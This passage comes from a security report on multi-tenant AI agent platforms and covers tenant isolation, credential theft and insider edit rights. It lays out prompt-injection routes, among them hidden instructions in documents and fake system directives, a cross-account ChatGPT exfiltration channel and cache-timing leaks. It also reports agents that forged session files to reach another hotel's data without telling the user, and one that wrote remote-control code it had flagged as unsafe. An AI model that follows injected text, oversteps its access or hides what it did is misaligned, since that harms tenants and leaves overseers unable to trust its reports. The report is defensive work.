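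Official guidance has also been slow to cover agents. CISA updated its insider-threat guide in September 2026 for the first time since 2020. SecureWorld reports that the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees, but not the risks from agents or machine identities.

Rogue Agent and the ServiceNow test show what an insider could do, but researchers played the insider in both cases. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, describes AppOmni's finding as "risk research, not an incident report". Verizon's chapter on misuse of access gives no confirmed case of an employee misusing a workplace agent, and neither do Varonis or AppOmni. Such cases may well exist unreported, since an employer that dismisses someone quietly has little reason to publish the details. For now, tenant insiders belong in a threat model because of their access, and any precise estimate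 of how likely they are to misuse an agent would be a guess.

### Checking edit rights, credentials, approvals and leavers

The tenant should make these checks because it knows who its employees are and what they should be able to do. The operator has to supply the lists and logs.

The tenant should first find out who can edit, publish and share each agent. Editing changes the agent's instructions, tools or code, publishing puts a new version into use, and sharing decides who can use it. A person may need only one of these rights. The tenant should also find out whether each editor can add code and where that code runs.

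This check fails if the tenant looks only at permissions attached to individual agents. Administrators could also grant the Dialogflow permission for a whole project, so someone might be missing from all 15 agents' own lists and still be able to edit them all. Group membership can hide access in the same way. The check also fails if it covers only people. In the ServiceNow test, the ordinary employee had no right to use either agent, and the damage came from one agent's ability to find another. The list therefore needs a column showing which other agents can call each agent.

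For each tool, the tenant should establish whether the agent uses the credentials of the person asking, the agent's maker or a service account. The AI Agent Index describes two separate settings in ServiceNow, one for who can discover or run an agent and another for what data the agent can reach when it runs. A tenant that sets only the first could give 30 people access to an agent without noticing that it can read the payroll folder.

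A tenant can test whether an agent gives employees access they shouldn't have by creating a dummy payroll record, logging in as an employee who can't open it, and asking the agent for its contents. If the agent returns them, it is using someone else's authority. If it doesn't, it may still have access, because the model might comply with a different wording, so the tester should also check the credential's permissions. Each tool needs its own test, since the agent may use different credentials for each, such as the employee's token for documents and its maker's for email.

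An agent that passes all four could still fail the way ServiceNow's did. To test for that, an ordinary employee should put a harmless instruction in a ticket, and an administrator should then run the agent on it. The tester can look for record changes the administrator did not request.

The tenant should then find out whether an edit needs a second person's approval. Gardner and colleagues include separation of duties and control of system changes among their 22 recommended practices, and both apply here. The simplest test is to ask an editor to make a harmless change and try to publish it alone. If the change goes live, a second person's approval was not required in practice, even if the policy requires it.

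Reviewing the malicious Code Block before it ran could have stopped Rogue Agent, but a weekly review of the live agents would have been too late because the original code was already back in place. Approval can also fail if the reviewer doesn't understand code or if the editor can change the instructions after approval. An administrator who can switch off the approval rule is effectively exempt from it. Text that an agent reads while it works, such as a support ticket, never goes through approval.

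Reviewing every change may also take more time than a tenant has. If the 15 agents each change four times a month, the reviewer has 60 edits to read, and after a few weeks may approve them without reading. It is better to require a second person's approval only for changes to code, tools, credentials and sharing, and to instructions that affect payments or access. Corrections to a greeting can go through with a record of who made them. A short change in wording can still alter what an agent does, so the tenant should sample the edits that skip review.

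The CERT researchers recorded termination as a source of stress in 375 incidents and resignation in 245, far more than any other source. These figures suggest that a departure is a good time to review someone's activity, though they don't show that most leavers are dangerous, because the collection contains no employees who left without incident. Verizon recommends reviewing recent activity when someone with access to the most sensitive data resigns or loses their job, and says this simple control has caught many breaches. On an agent platform, the review should cover the person's questions, the documents behind the answers, and recent edits to agents. The tenant also needs to know what happens to an agent when its maker leaves.

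Closing a former employee's account may not end their access. An agent they built might keep running on a token they authorised months earlier, or send a weekly report to their private email address. If the agent instead stops when the account closes, colleagues who depend on it may ask IT to reopen the account, which would restore the former employee's access.

The tenant can test its procedure by choosing someone who left last month and tracing every agent, stored token, scheduled task and sharing link that person created. Each agent needs a new owner or a shutdown date. If each of the platform's 600 agents has one maker and a tenth of the makers leave each year, the 40 tenants together will have to make this decision about 60 times a year. A new owner should give the agent credentials limited to its job, since using their own credentials would repeat the finance manager's mistake.

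## Tenants who reach other tenants' data

A hostile tenant has an account, administrator rights in its own workspace and agents to experiment with. Someone who steals a customer's administrator login has the same access. Either attacker can try to read other customers' data through a data query, by breaking out of the environment where agents run code, or by passing information through a service or cache that tenants share.

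### How far one query can reach

When a tool takes a tenant ID as an argument, injected text can change which tenant the model names, and the server checks only that the user may access that tenant. Baig and colleagues, who call such an agent a stochastic deputy, give the data that one successful injection can reach as

$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

Here $p$ is the user, $\mathcal{E}(p)$ is the set of tenants the user may access, and $\text{Rows}(t)$ is tenant $t$'s data. The large symbol means union, so the result is all those tenants' data combined.

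Suppose a consultant has legitimate access to 8 of the invented platform's 40 tenants and is working for one of them. A single injection into the consultant's agent exposes all eight, including seven unrelated to the request. The accounts clerk can access only her employer's tenant, so an injection into her agent exposes just that one. An operator should therefore look for the few users with very wide access, because the average number of tenants per user would hide them.

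A hostile tenant can also reach a competitor's data through a consultant who works for both companies. The tenant can put a document with hidden instructions in its own workspace and wait for the consultant's agent to read it. The agent could then fetch the competitor's prices and include them in a report for the tenant. Every permission check would pass, because the consultant is allowed to read both companies' data.

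Baig and colleagues propose removing the tenant ID from the tool's schema and having the server read it from a signed token, which the agent cannot alter without the identity provider's private key. This alone doesn't limit the consultant's exposure to one tenant, because a token that lists all eight may still let the agent choose among them. The paper's guarantee only keeps the agent within that list.

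To limit the consultant to one tenant at a time, the operator has to issue a token for a single tenant and make the consultant switch tenants outside the agent, for example from a menu at login. Each switch should also start a new conversation. Arceo and Narsing warn that long conversations can carry data across tenant boundaries if the platform doesn't recheck permissions at each turn.

### What agents did in 373 trials

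Baig and colleagues tested the tenant parameter on a hotel-management system in which each hotel was a tenant. The system is run by Fandaqah, the Saudi company where three of the four authors work. The agent's user could access three hotels but was working on one, and the researchers counted any data from another hotel as a leak. They took the results from the server's log rather than from the agent's account of what it had done.

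The experiment consisted of 373 trials with eight model configurations and three versions of the tools. The first version took a hotel ID and checked it against the user's access. The second didn't take a hotel ID, and the server got the hotel from the session. The third added an instruction to the first version never to fetch another hotel's data.

In 41 trials of the version with a checked hotel ID, the user gave an ordinary reason for wanting another hotel's figures, such as a comparison between properties. The agent tried to fetch them in 26 trials, and the server returned them every time. The other 15 trials all used GPT-5.6 models, which did not try. Some agents raised a concern about authorisation before supplying the figures.

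The server was bound to accept all 26 calls, because its rule allowed access to all three hotels, and a real user with that access might have had a good reason to make them. The result does confirm that checking a user's overall access won't keep an agent within the current task. How often the models tried such calls is more informative, because the design did not determine it in advance.

More obvious attacks, using either a fake system directive or an instruction hidden in a guest's note, succeeded in 46 of 132 trials when the hotel ID was available. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each followed the fake directive in all 18 of their trials, while Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models never did. The note worked on Gemini in 9 of 18 trials and on GPT-5.4 mini in none. An operator that changes models could therefore get a very different leak rate without changing its own code.

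Claude supplied the other hotel's figures in all 18 pretext trials without the added instruction and in none of 18 with it. Claude and the GPT-5.6 models together had no leaks in 33 pretext trials with the instruction, but so few trials cannot rule out a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

After the researchers removed the hotel ID, no tool call could request another hotel's data, but the agent still obtained it in 12 of 56 pretext trials. The test setup kept the session's hotel number in an ordinary file, and the agents changed the number or made a new file with a different one. Gemini did this in 11 of its 13 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in one of 13. The agent did not tell the user what it had done in any of the 12 trials.

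All 12 had a shell, which let them run system commands and edit files. A shell made the forgery possible, but some models didn't use it that way. Claude forged nothing in 15 trials with a shell or in 15 without one. An operator can't count on a future model behaving the same way, so it should store the file or token that sets the tenant somewhere the agent can't change it.

The forgeries were also easy to miss. The researchers' first detector looked for agents using a different session file and caught only 5 of the 12, because the other 7 had edited the file they were given. The researchers found all 12 by checking which hotel was active at each call. Some other agents used a session file from a neighbouring trial, so their actions were logged under that trial. On a live platform, a log that identifies callers only by their credentials could similarly record a theft as the victim's own action.

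Fandaqah's live service uses signed tokens instead of a writable file. The researchers sent it seven kinds of missing, altered or invalid credentials, and it rejected them all. This supports their claim that the forgery would fail there, although they did not run the same test with a valid token.

The percentages come from one company's system and shouldn't be used to estimate leaks elsewhere. The authors have an interest in the design, and the two small local models had too few trials to give useful rates. The database experiments only read data, so they provide no evidence about injected changes or deletions. The mechanism should carry over to other platforms. If the model can choose the tenant, or edit whatever records the choice, a correct access check still leaves all of the user's tenants exposed.

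### Missing filters in tables and searches

A user with access to one tenant can receive another's data if a query lacks a tenant filter. The query runs without an error and returns the extra rows. When developers write the filter separately in every tool, they have to include it for each table the tool reads. If each of the invented platform's 120 tools reads ten tables, they could forget the filter in 1,200 places.

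Filtering only the main table by tenant may still expose other tenants' data. Suppose a query correctly selects one hotel's bookings and then looks up each guest in a table that several hotels share. A returning guest's record may belong to a hotel where they stayed before. In the worst case at Fandaqah, 15.72% of rows in one table referred to another tenant's record, and every such record the researchers inspected included a name and phone number. Another link from the same table crossed tenants in 0.0014% of rows, so a reviewer has to check every link to judge the risk.

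Document search can also leak data between tenants. Arceo and Narsing found that searches without an access check did so in 98–100% of their probes. The probes deliberately looked for another tenant's data, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly every ordinary search would leak it.

The timing of the check also affects the quality of the results. If the platform finds the ten best matches and then removes nine that belong to other tenants, the user gets one document even if her company has more good matches. Arceo and Narsing recommend document databases that apply the tenant filter during the search. Unusually short lists of results suggest that a platform is filtering too late.

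The operator can test both kinds of query by putting a dummy record with a unique phrase in each tenant's data and searching for that phrase from every other tenant. This takes 40 × 39 = 1,560 checks per tool, which a script can run after each software release. The script should use a separate login for each tenant, because a test account with access to all 40 would retrieve the records legitimately.

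### Code that runs on shared servers

Some platforms let tenants run code, so a hostile tenant can attack the servers without going through a data query. Eykholt and colleagues found this in their second penetration test, of a service for building chatbot agents. Customers could use ready-made tools or write their own, and could publish an agent at a public address.

A Python interpreter and a custom tool builder ran the customer's code on the service's servers. The testers asked the model to write code that would give them remote control of the container where it ran. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder also had a debugging screen that ran tools without involving the model, so an attacker could have run code there even if the model had refused.

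The container could connect to any outside address and had access to sensitive resources on the host machine. It also held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, which could help an intruder get further into the system. The developers built the service for experimentation and expected customers to add protection before using their agents for real work. But customers could not isolate their code from other customers' code on the operator's servers.

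The container's storage also kept data after a session ended, and the testers found that later containers could still access it. This created a risk that one user could read another's files. A hostile tenant might also be able to leave a harmful file for the next user's code to load, though the paper doesn't report a test of this. The paper also doesn't report that the testers read a real customer's data, or how many customers used the service. The finding is good evidence of weak isolation, but it doesn't show how much data an attacker could have taken.

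Rogue Agent had a related cause, but there the attacker and the affected agents belonged to the same customer.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend running agent code under an account with few permissions, limiting its outside connections to an approved list, and removing secrets from the container. An operator can check for leftover data by having one test tenant write a harmless marker everywhere its code can reach, then searching for the marker from another tenant after the first tenant's session ends.

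A single negative result proves little because the second session may run on a different machine. If the platform assigns sessions at random among 20 machines, one attempt has a 5% chance of reaching the first session's machine. After 60 attempts, the chance of reaching it at least once is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The operator could also send both sessions to the same machine, but a test setting that does this may skip the normal clean-up, so the operator should still run the random test.

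### The hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

Blocking outside connections stops agent code from downloading the software packages it often needs, so OpenAI gave ChatGPT's containers access to an internal package service. Alexey Bukhteyev's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (Check Point Research, September 2026) describes how this service let containers from different accounts exchange data.

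The containers could not contact each other directly. But according to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, their credentials for the package service let them edit labels on stored items as well as download the items. A container from one account could write text in a label, and a container from another account could read it. Check Point confirmed this with a test label.

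To steal data, the attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's ChatGPT session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained the instruction, or use a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its settings.

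When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and also fetched a command that the attacker had left in a label. It carried out the command and put the result in a label for the attacker to collect. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account.

The attacker therefore could not target just any ChatGPT account, and could get only what the victim's session had permission to read. On the invented platform, one writable package service might connect all 600 agents, but only agents that had taken in the attacker's instruction would leak data.

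The victim had little chance of noticing in time. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only sign was a label beside the answer, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the email. A company watching for connections to suspicious outside servers would also have missed the transfer, because the data moved through OpenAI's own package service. In ShadowLeak, an earlier attack that the security company Radware demonstrated in 2025, the ChatGPT agent sent data to a server the attacker controlled.

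OpenAI confirmed it had shut down the package service involved, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point finished its report. eSecurity Planet describes a demonstration and mentions no real victims. But according to medianet, Check Point says the same internal service played a part in the later compromise of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If so, the weakness mattered beyond this demonstration, though the claim comes from the company that found it.

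Shutting down one service doesn't remove similar channels elsewhere. An operator should list every service that containers from two tenants can reach, then check whether either tenant's credentials can write anything there, including labels, filenames and comments. Agent code normally needs only download rights to a package service. If agents have to upload packages, each tenant should have a separate area that the others can't read.

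Users can reduce the damage by disconnecting apps they don't need. eSecurity Planet also recommends OpenAI's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. On a company platform, the administrator should make these choices, since employees across 40 tenants are unlikely to make them consistently.

### What a fast answer can reveal

Information can leak between tenants through a shared cache even if neither can write labels or read the other's files. Model servers often save the calculations for the beginning of a prompt so that they can respond faster to other prompts that begin the same way. If tenants share this prompt cache, one can send a guess at another's text and measure how long the reply takes to start. A fast start suggests that someone recently sent the same text.

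Suppose a competitor's agent always begins its prompts with a standard contract followed by a price. A hostile tenant that knows the contract's wording could try 200 possible prices and look for the one whose reply starts soonest. The tenant needs to know all the text before the price because the cache matches prompts from the beginning. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating it soon afterwards will give a fast reply even if the guess was wrong. Changes in network speed and server load also make the delay harder to measure.

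Such an attack is much less efficient than stealing a mailbox. It works best when the attacker knows nearly all of the text and needs to learn one fact with few possible values.

The operator can separate the caches by starting every prompt with a secret random value for each tenant, so that no other tenant can send a prompt that begins the same way. However, tenants then no longer share the saved work for common instructions. If the operator's standard instructions are 5,000 tokens (pieces of text that the model processes), the server must process them once for each of the 40 tenants, or 200,000 tokens, each time the cache needs refilling.

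An upstream model provider that separates caches by customer may not protect tenants from each other. If the operator sends every tenant's requests through one provider account, the provider sees a single customer and may let all of its requests share a cache. The operator should ask how the provider separates caches, then test the answer by sending a long, unusual prompt from one tenant and repeating it from another. It should use a new prompt for each trial and compare the response times for the repeated prompts with those for prompts nobody has sent before. It should run the test again when the provider changes its service. Some providers also report how much of a request came from the cache, and if the operator passes that number to tenants, an attacker would not need to measure response times.

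A cache of finished answers is more dangerous because it could give one tenant the actual text written for another. The platform should include the tenant's identity when it looks up a stored answer, even when two tenants ask the same question.

### Choosing how to separate tenants

An operator can filter data by tenant in its own software, have the database enforce the filter, or give each tenant a separate runtime. These options differ most in what an attacker gains by bypassing them.

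| Choice | Main cost | What a bypass yields | What it leaves shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the platform's software | Careful control of every route to the database | Data from all 40 tenants | The database, code servers, package services and caches |
| Scope enforced by the database | Rules or protected views for every tenant table | An error if the attacker queries a protected table directly | Code servers, package services and caches |
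| Separate runtime per tenant | 40 runtimes to run and update | One tenant's runtime, plus anything its credentials can reach | Any database, package service or model cache the runtimes still use |

Baig and colleagues built the software filter as a single module that adds the tenant condition to every query. If a developer sends a query without that condition, the program stops with an error. But the module's database account can read every table, so code that connects to the database without going through the module can get every tenant's data.

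In the database-enforced version, the account can read only views, which are restricted versions of the tables, so a direct query to an underlying table fails. This protection is stronger, but some databases support it better than others. In MySQL, the application account can change the variable that holds the tenant list, so an attacker who can run their own database commands may be able to add tenants to the list. SQL Server can make that setting read-only for the length of the connection.

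The stronger option, database views, was also faster for users with access to many tenants. At ten tenants, a test query took about 1.1 seconds with the software filter and 0.9 seconds with the views. At 20, it took 10.1 seconds with the filter and 1.5 with the views. The researchers attribute the filter's sudden slowdown to a missing database index, but they couldn't add one to confirm this. Fandaqah still used the software filter in production, because changing the main database required separate approval, and the researchers had tested blocking direct queries only on a local copy.

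Reusing database connections can undermine either version. If a connection keeps the last user's tenant list, the next user could receive that person's data from a normal query, and the log may show nothing wrong. Fandaqah avoided this by opening a new connection for every request, which added 638 milliseconds each time, although part of that delay came from the researchers' remote connection. They suggest reusing connections and resetting the tenant list each time, but they had not built this. An operator that does so should test that the system refuses the request if the reset fails.

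Giving each tenant a separate runtime addresses the weak isolation in IBM's second test, but the cost grows with the number of tenants, even if many rarely use the platform. An operator could reduce the cost by separating only tenants that run their own code, or by creating a clean container for each run. Neither arrangement alone would have prevented the ChatGPT leak, because those accounts already had separate containers but shared a writable package service.

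For most shared platforms, enforcing tenant scope in the database is the better first step, because mistakes in individual tools are common and a failure of the software filter can expose every customer. If tenants can run code, isolated runtimes are just as urgent, since that code may be able to find credentials or services the database rules don't cover. A software filter is a reasonable temporary measure where the operator can't yet change the database. To check which protection is in place, a reviewer can query a customer table directly with the application's database account. If the query returns rows, the tenants depend on the software filter, even if the vendor's diagram shows otherwise.

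## Service accounts and the authority agents borrow

The application's database account is a service account, and whoever controls the software that uses it has the account's permissions. A tenant insider might gain that control by editing an agent, a hostile tenant by running code, a publisher by updating a tool, and an outsider by placing text that an agent will read. An operator employee might copy the stored credential. The actor table should therefore list a service account under "must still obtain" for every actor who could get one.

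Companies used service accounts long before they had agents, but agents make the accounts more valuable to steal. A backup program does the same job every night, so an administrator can work out which permissions it needs. Users may ask an agent for almost anything, so administrators are tempted to grant it broad permissions in advance to keep requests from failing. The credential also has to be available where the agent runs, close to code the agent has written and text it has read. If a thief uses the credential, the theft is hard to spot in the log because the extra calls appear under the agent's account, among the thousands it makes anyway.

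Cloud providers usually supply the credential through a metadata service, an internal address where a program can look up details of its machine and collect a temporary credential for its account. The metadata service can't distinguish the agent's own code from code an attacker has added, so either can collect the credential.

### Google's managed accounts

Palo Alto Networks' *Double Agents* describes how the company's Unit 42 research team tested Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for hosting agents. The researchers deployed their own agent with a tool that queried the metadata service whenever someone used the agent. The query returned the credential of a service account that Google creates and manages in each customer's project. Google calls this kind of account a "service agent", a name unrelated to AI.

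By default, the account could read every storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's project. If the operator of the invented platform kept all 40 tenants' documents in one project, one tenant's agent could read the other 39 tenants' documents. If each tenant had a separate project, the same credential would expose only one tenant's files.

The credential also worked on some of Google's own systems. The researchers downloaded private container images, the packaged software behind Agent Engine, and found others they hadn't known about. An ordinary customer account could not open the repositories that held these images. An attacker could study the images for further flaws, although the researchers do not report reaching any other customer's data.

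Palo Alto Networks' researchers could not open a restricted Google bucket named in one file they obtained, because they lacked permission. Google told them that the service account cannot alter production images, so an attacker could not use it to plant code in other customers' agents. Palo Alto Networks repeats this assurance but reports no test of its own.

The stolen token also could not read Workspace data, such as Gmail messages and Drive files. A Google token's access depends on both its scopes, which list the services it may call, and its account's permissions, which determine what it may do there. The stolen token had scopes for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, which customers could not remove, but its account had no permission to read anything in those services. If an administrator later granted that permission, a thief could use a token with these scopes to read the data.

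The Unit 42 team started with the right to deploy an agent, which many employees don't have. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber reached the same kind of account starting from less access. They found that a user who could update an existing agent could add code to one of its tools. They hid theirs in a currency converter, and it ran when someone used the tool. The Google-managed account's credential then let them read all the chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and the storage buckets. They didn't need storage permissions to upload the altered agent, because Google's service would accept code from a public bucket in any account.

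Their other route required only a read-only role and went through Ray on Vertex AI, a Google service that spreads a computation across many machines. A user with the "Vertex AI Viewer" role could click a link in Google's console and get full control of the main machine in the group. From there the user could take another managed account's credential and change data in storage buckets and BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Reviewing access by role name would not have revealed this risk.

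In the Ray test, the account had permission to create credentials for other service accounts, but the stolen token's scopes blocked those operations. In Palo Alto Networks' test, missing permissions kept the researchers out of Workspace even though the scopes were too broad. A reviewer who checks only scopes or only permissions will therefore misjudge what a stolen token can do.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and passed their report to its product team. After the Unit 42 study, Google revised its documentation and advised customers to replace the default account with their own service account. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* also describes the documentation change as Google's remedy. Google has since changed the deployment process too, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work.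 Palo Alto Networks does not report that Google reduced the default permissions, so a customer who never reads the new documentation may still be using the broad account.

### Amazon's AgentCore

Agents on AWS's Bedrock AgentCore run with an execution role, a set of AWS permissions that they use through temporary credentials. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* shows that anyone with the `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` permission could run commands as administrator on the machine running an agent and read its role's credentials. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes this permission. The commands did not pass through the model, so its guardrails had no effect. Agents that required a signed web token from callers rejected the commands.

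BeyondTrust published another route on 28 September 2026, which began with the name of a software package. AgentCore's Python toolkit had a helper that inserted the name into an installation command. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) explains that the helper rejected names containing any of five characters but missed another that could start a new command. AWS replaced the check in April. Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust then found a way past the new check, which AWS fixed in July. AWS published its bulletin on the original flaw, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), only on 17 June, and a customer who upgraded in response still had the second flaw for about another month.

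According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, the theft required a vulnerable version of the toolkit, a code-running tool with a role attached, and a way for the attacker to influence the package name. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) describes the attacker as an authenticated user, but BeyondTrust also lists text an agent has processed and files in an untrusted code repository as possible sources of the package name. If an agent reads either, an outsider who can only place text may be able to use the flaw, so the flaw belongs in that actor's row as well as the tenant insider's.

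The isolation around the code held throughout and kept the attacker's commands inside their own small virtual machine, but the credentials the attacker found there also worked outside it. An operator that reports a sound sandbox should therefore also state which credentials are inside.

BeyondTrust points out that AgentCore's code-running and browser tools can work without a role, which leaves no role credentials to steal. AgentCore's agent runtimes always need a role, and Zenity Labs, another security research group, found that the default role was too broad. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that a single prompt could make an agent hand over its temporary credentials. An attacker could then use them to read the code and stored conversations of other agents in the same AWS account and region. Zenity told AWS in December 2025.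 By February 2026, AWS had switched AgentCore to a stricter version of the metadata service, but it did not address the excessive permissions until September.

BeyondTrust also checked what a customer would see in the logs. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity, recorded the creation of an agent but not the calls the researchers used to get credentials. A customer could turn on extra logging to record who made each call and when, but not the command itself. A separate log recorded commands automatically for agent runtimes, but the customer had to set one up for the code-running tool. No AWS log showed what happened inside a browser tool session.

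### The theft of Drift's tokens

Researchers carried out all of these tests, but in August 2025 thieves stole tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites, and used them against hundreds of its customers. Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens, a common kind of delegated token, for each customer so that the chatbot could connect to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where companies keep sales records and support cases.

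The theft started well before August. Salesloft said in a statement, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, that an intruder used its GitHub account between March and June. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

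Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that a thief exported large amounts of Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services. The thief used valid tokens and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce. On 9 August, the thief also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

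Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline in UTC. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with the Drift integration's credential at 22:14 on 12 August. Over the next four days, the thief looked at how Cloudflare stored its support cases, counted them, and checked how much data an account could request from Salesforce. At 11:11 on 17 August, the thief logged in from a new address and started a bulk export, which took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Twenty-four seconds later, the thief deleted the export job, but Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the events from the remaining logs.

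On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft's public notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two services but did not mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025), so a customer could have followed the advice and had no reason to check its logs. Cloudflare heard about the theft on 23 August, six days after the export. On 28 August, Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially stolen, including those for services other than Salesforce.

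The stolen support cases contained whatever Cloudflare's customers had typed into them. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let programs use its services. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use of them. An agent platform collects similar secrets in conversations and agents' memories, so a thief who can read those may find credentials for systems the agent never used.

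The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A company that used Drift only for website questions was exposed if it had connected Drift to Salesforce. The theft involved no prompt injection or change in a model's behaviour. Each customer's token opened only that customer's systems, but Salesloft kept the tokens together. If the operator of the invented platform gives each of the 40 tenants a separate token but keeps all 40 in one store, anyone who copies the store can reach every tenant.

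### One employee's consent at Vercel

A theft in 2026 involved AI Office Suite, a workspace released by Context.ai in June 2025 where AI agents help users make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes the suite as a consumer product and says the incident did not affect business customers' installations. According to Trend Micro, the intrusion began around February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai.

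Intruders got into Context.ai's AWS environment and probably took OAuth tokens from some users of its software suite. They used one token to get into the Google Workspace of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Context.ai said in a statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), that Vercel was not a customer. But at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions.

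Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over that employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into Vercel's systems. Trend Micro reports that this exposed the environment variables of a limited number of customer projects. Environment variables are settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys.

The stolen token was limited to one user, but the attack reached Vercel's customers because of what that user's account could open. Vercel had never bought the product, so the connection would not have been in its purchasing records. Its administrators could have found or blocked the connection beforehand only through the Google Workspace settings for outside applications.

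### Choosing whose identity an agent uses

An operator can give the whole platform one service account, give each tenant or each agent its own, or have agents use tokens delegated by their users.

| Identity | What one stolen credential reaches on the invented platform | Service accounts to manage | Who appears in a tool's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account for the platform | 600 agents in 40 tenants | 1 | The platform |
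| One account per tenant | 15 agents on average | 40 | The tenant |
| One account per agent | 1 agent | 600 | The agent |
| Delegated user token | One user's rights, within the token's limits | None for user requests, but a token for each user and service | The user, and the agent if the token identifies it |

A single platform account is the easiest to set up, but it is hard to justify once the platform has more than one tenant. Every request reaches a tool under the same account, so keeping tenants apart depends on the operator's software. The operator also can't cut off one misbehaving agent without stopping all 600.

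Separate tenant accounts let a tool enforce the boundary between customers, but within a tenant, an agent that answers questions about holidays may share the permissions of the agent that pays suppliers. Giving each agent its own account fixes this but requires 15 times as many accounts. An operator will have to create them automatically, and if the script gives every new agent the same broad permissions, a thief who steals any of the 600 credentials gains almost as much as before.

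Delegated tokens work well for tasks a person has just requested, but less well for unattended ones. A nightly report, for example, needs a stored token, and the job may fail when the user changes roles or leaves. Users may also grant far more access than the agent needs, as the Vercel employee did.

The limits become harder to keep when one agent passes work to another. The token-exchange standard can record the whole chain of delegation, according to Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, but recording it does not make the authority any narrower. Muruaga proposes that software outside the model should work out a smaller set of permissions at every step. He writes a set of permissions as $S = (R, A, D, X)$, where $R$ is the resources an agent may use, $A$ the types of action, $D$ the classes of data, and $X$ the pairs of actions it may not combine. When one holder passes authority to another,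 the resources and the bans that apply from then on are

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{giver}} \cap R_{\text{receiver}}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{giver}} \cup X_{\text{receiver}}$$

The symbol $\cap$ keeps only what both sets contain, and $\cup$ keeps everything in either. $A$ and $D$ follow the same rule as $R$. Suppose the clerk may read and pay invoices, and the contract agent may read invoices and tender documents and send email. When the agent works for the clerk, it may only read invoices. If either side forbids reading confidential data and then emailing an outside address, the ban stays in force however many agents take part. No step can add a permission or remove a ban, so each agent in the chain can reach no more than the one before it.

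Muruaga tested the design by assuming that the attacker already controlled the model. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test CaMeL, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four subject areas. The success rate of attacks that manipulated data or actions fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. Preventing all data theft depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations, and Muruaga, an independent researcher, tested his own software.

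The design also assumes that the attacker must go through the platform's checkpoint. The attacker who stole Drift's tokens used them to call Salesforce directly, so the calls would have bypassed a checkpoint inside Drift. The receiving system therefore has to enforce the limits itself or accept calls only from the checkpoint.

For most platforms, delegated tokens are the better choice for requests from users, and each agent that works unattended should have its own account. Tenant accounts are a workable intermediate step for an operator that still has one account for everything, because creating 40 of them cuts the number of agents sharing an account from 600 to 15, which removes most of each account's reach.

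### Why a short lifetime may not stop a thief

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime, a 90-day credential will work for another 45 days on average, and a one-hour credential for another 30 minutes.

Thirty minutes can be enough time to steal data with a copied credential. The export from Cloudflare took 202 seconds, and a one-hour credential copied at a random moment would have at least that long left about 94% of the time. A short lifetime would still have made the preparation harder, because the thief was active in Cloudflare's system on five separate days and would have had to fit all of that activity into one hour.

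This benefit disappears if the thief can renew the credential. Many services issue a short-lived access token together with a refresh token, which software uses to get new access tokens without making the user log in again. According to The Hacker News, the thief in the Drift breach took refresh tokens too. If a refresh token works for 90 days, the thief can keep getting in for 90 days, even if each access token expires after an hour. An attacker whose code is still running beside an agent doesn't need a refresh token, because the code can request new credentials from the metadata service at any time.

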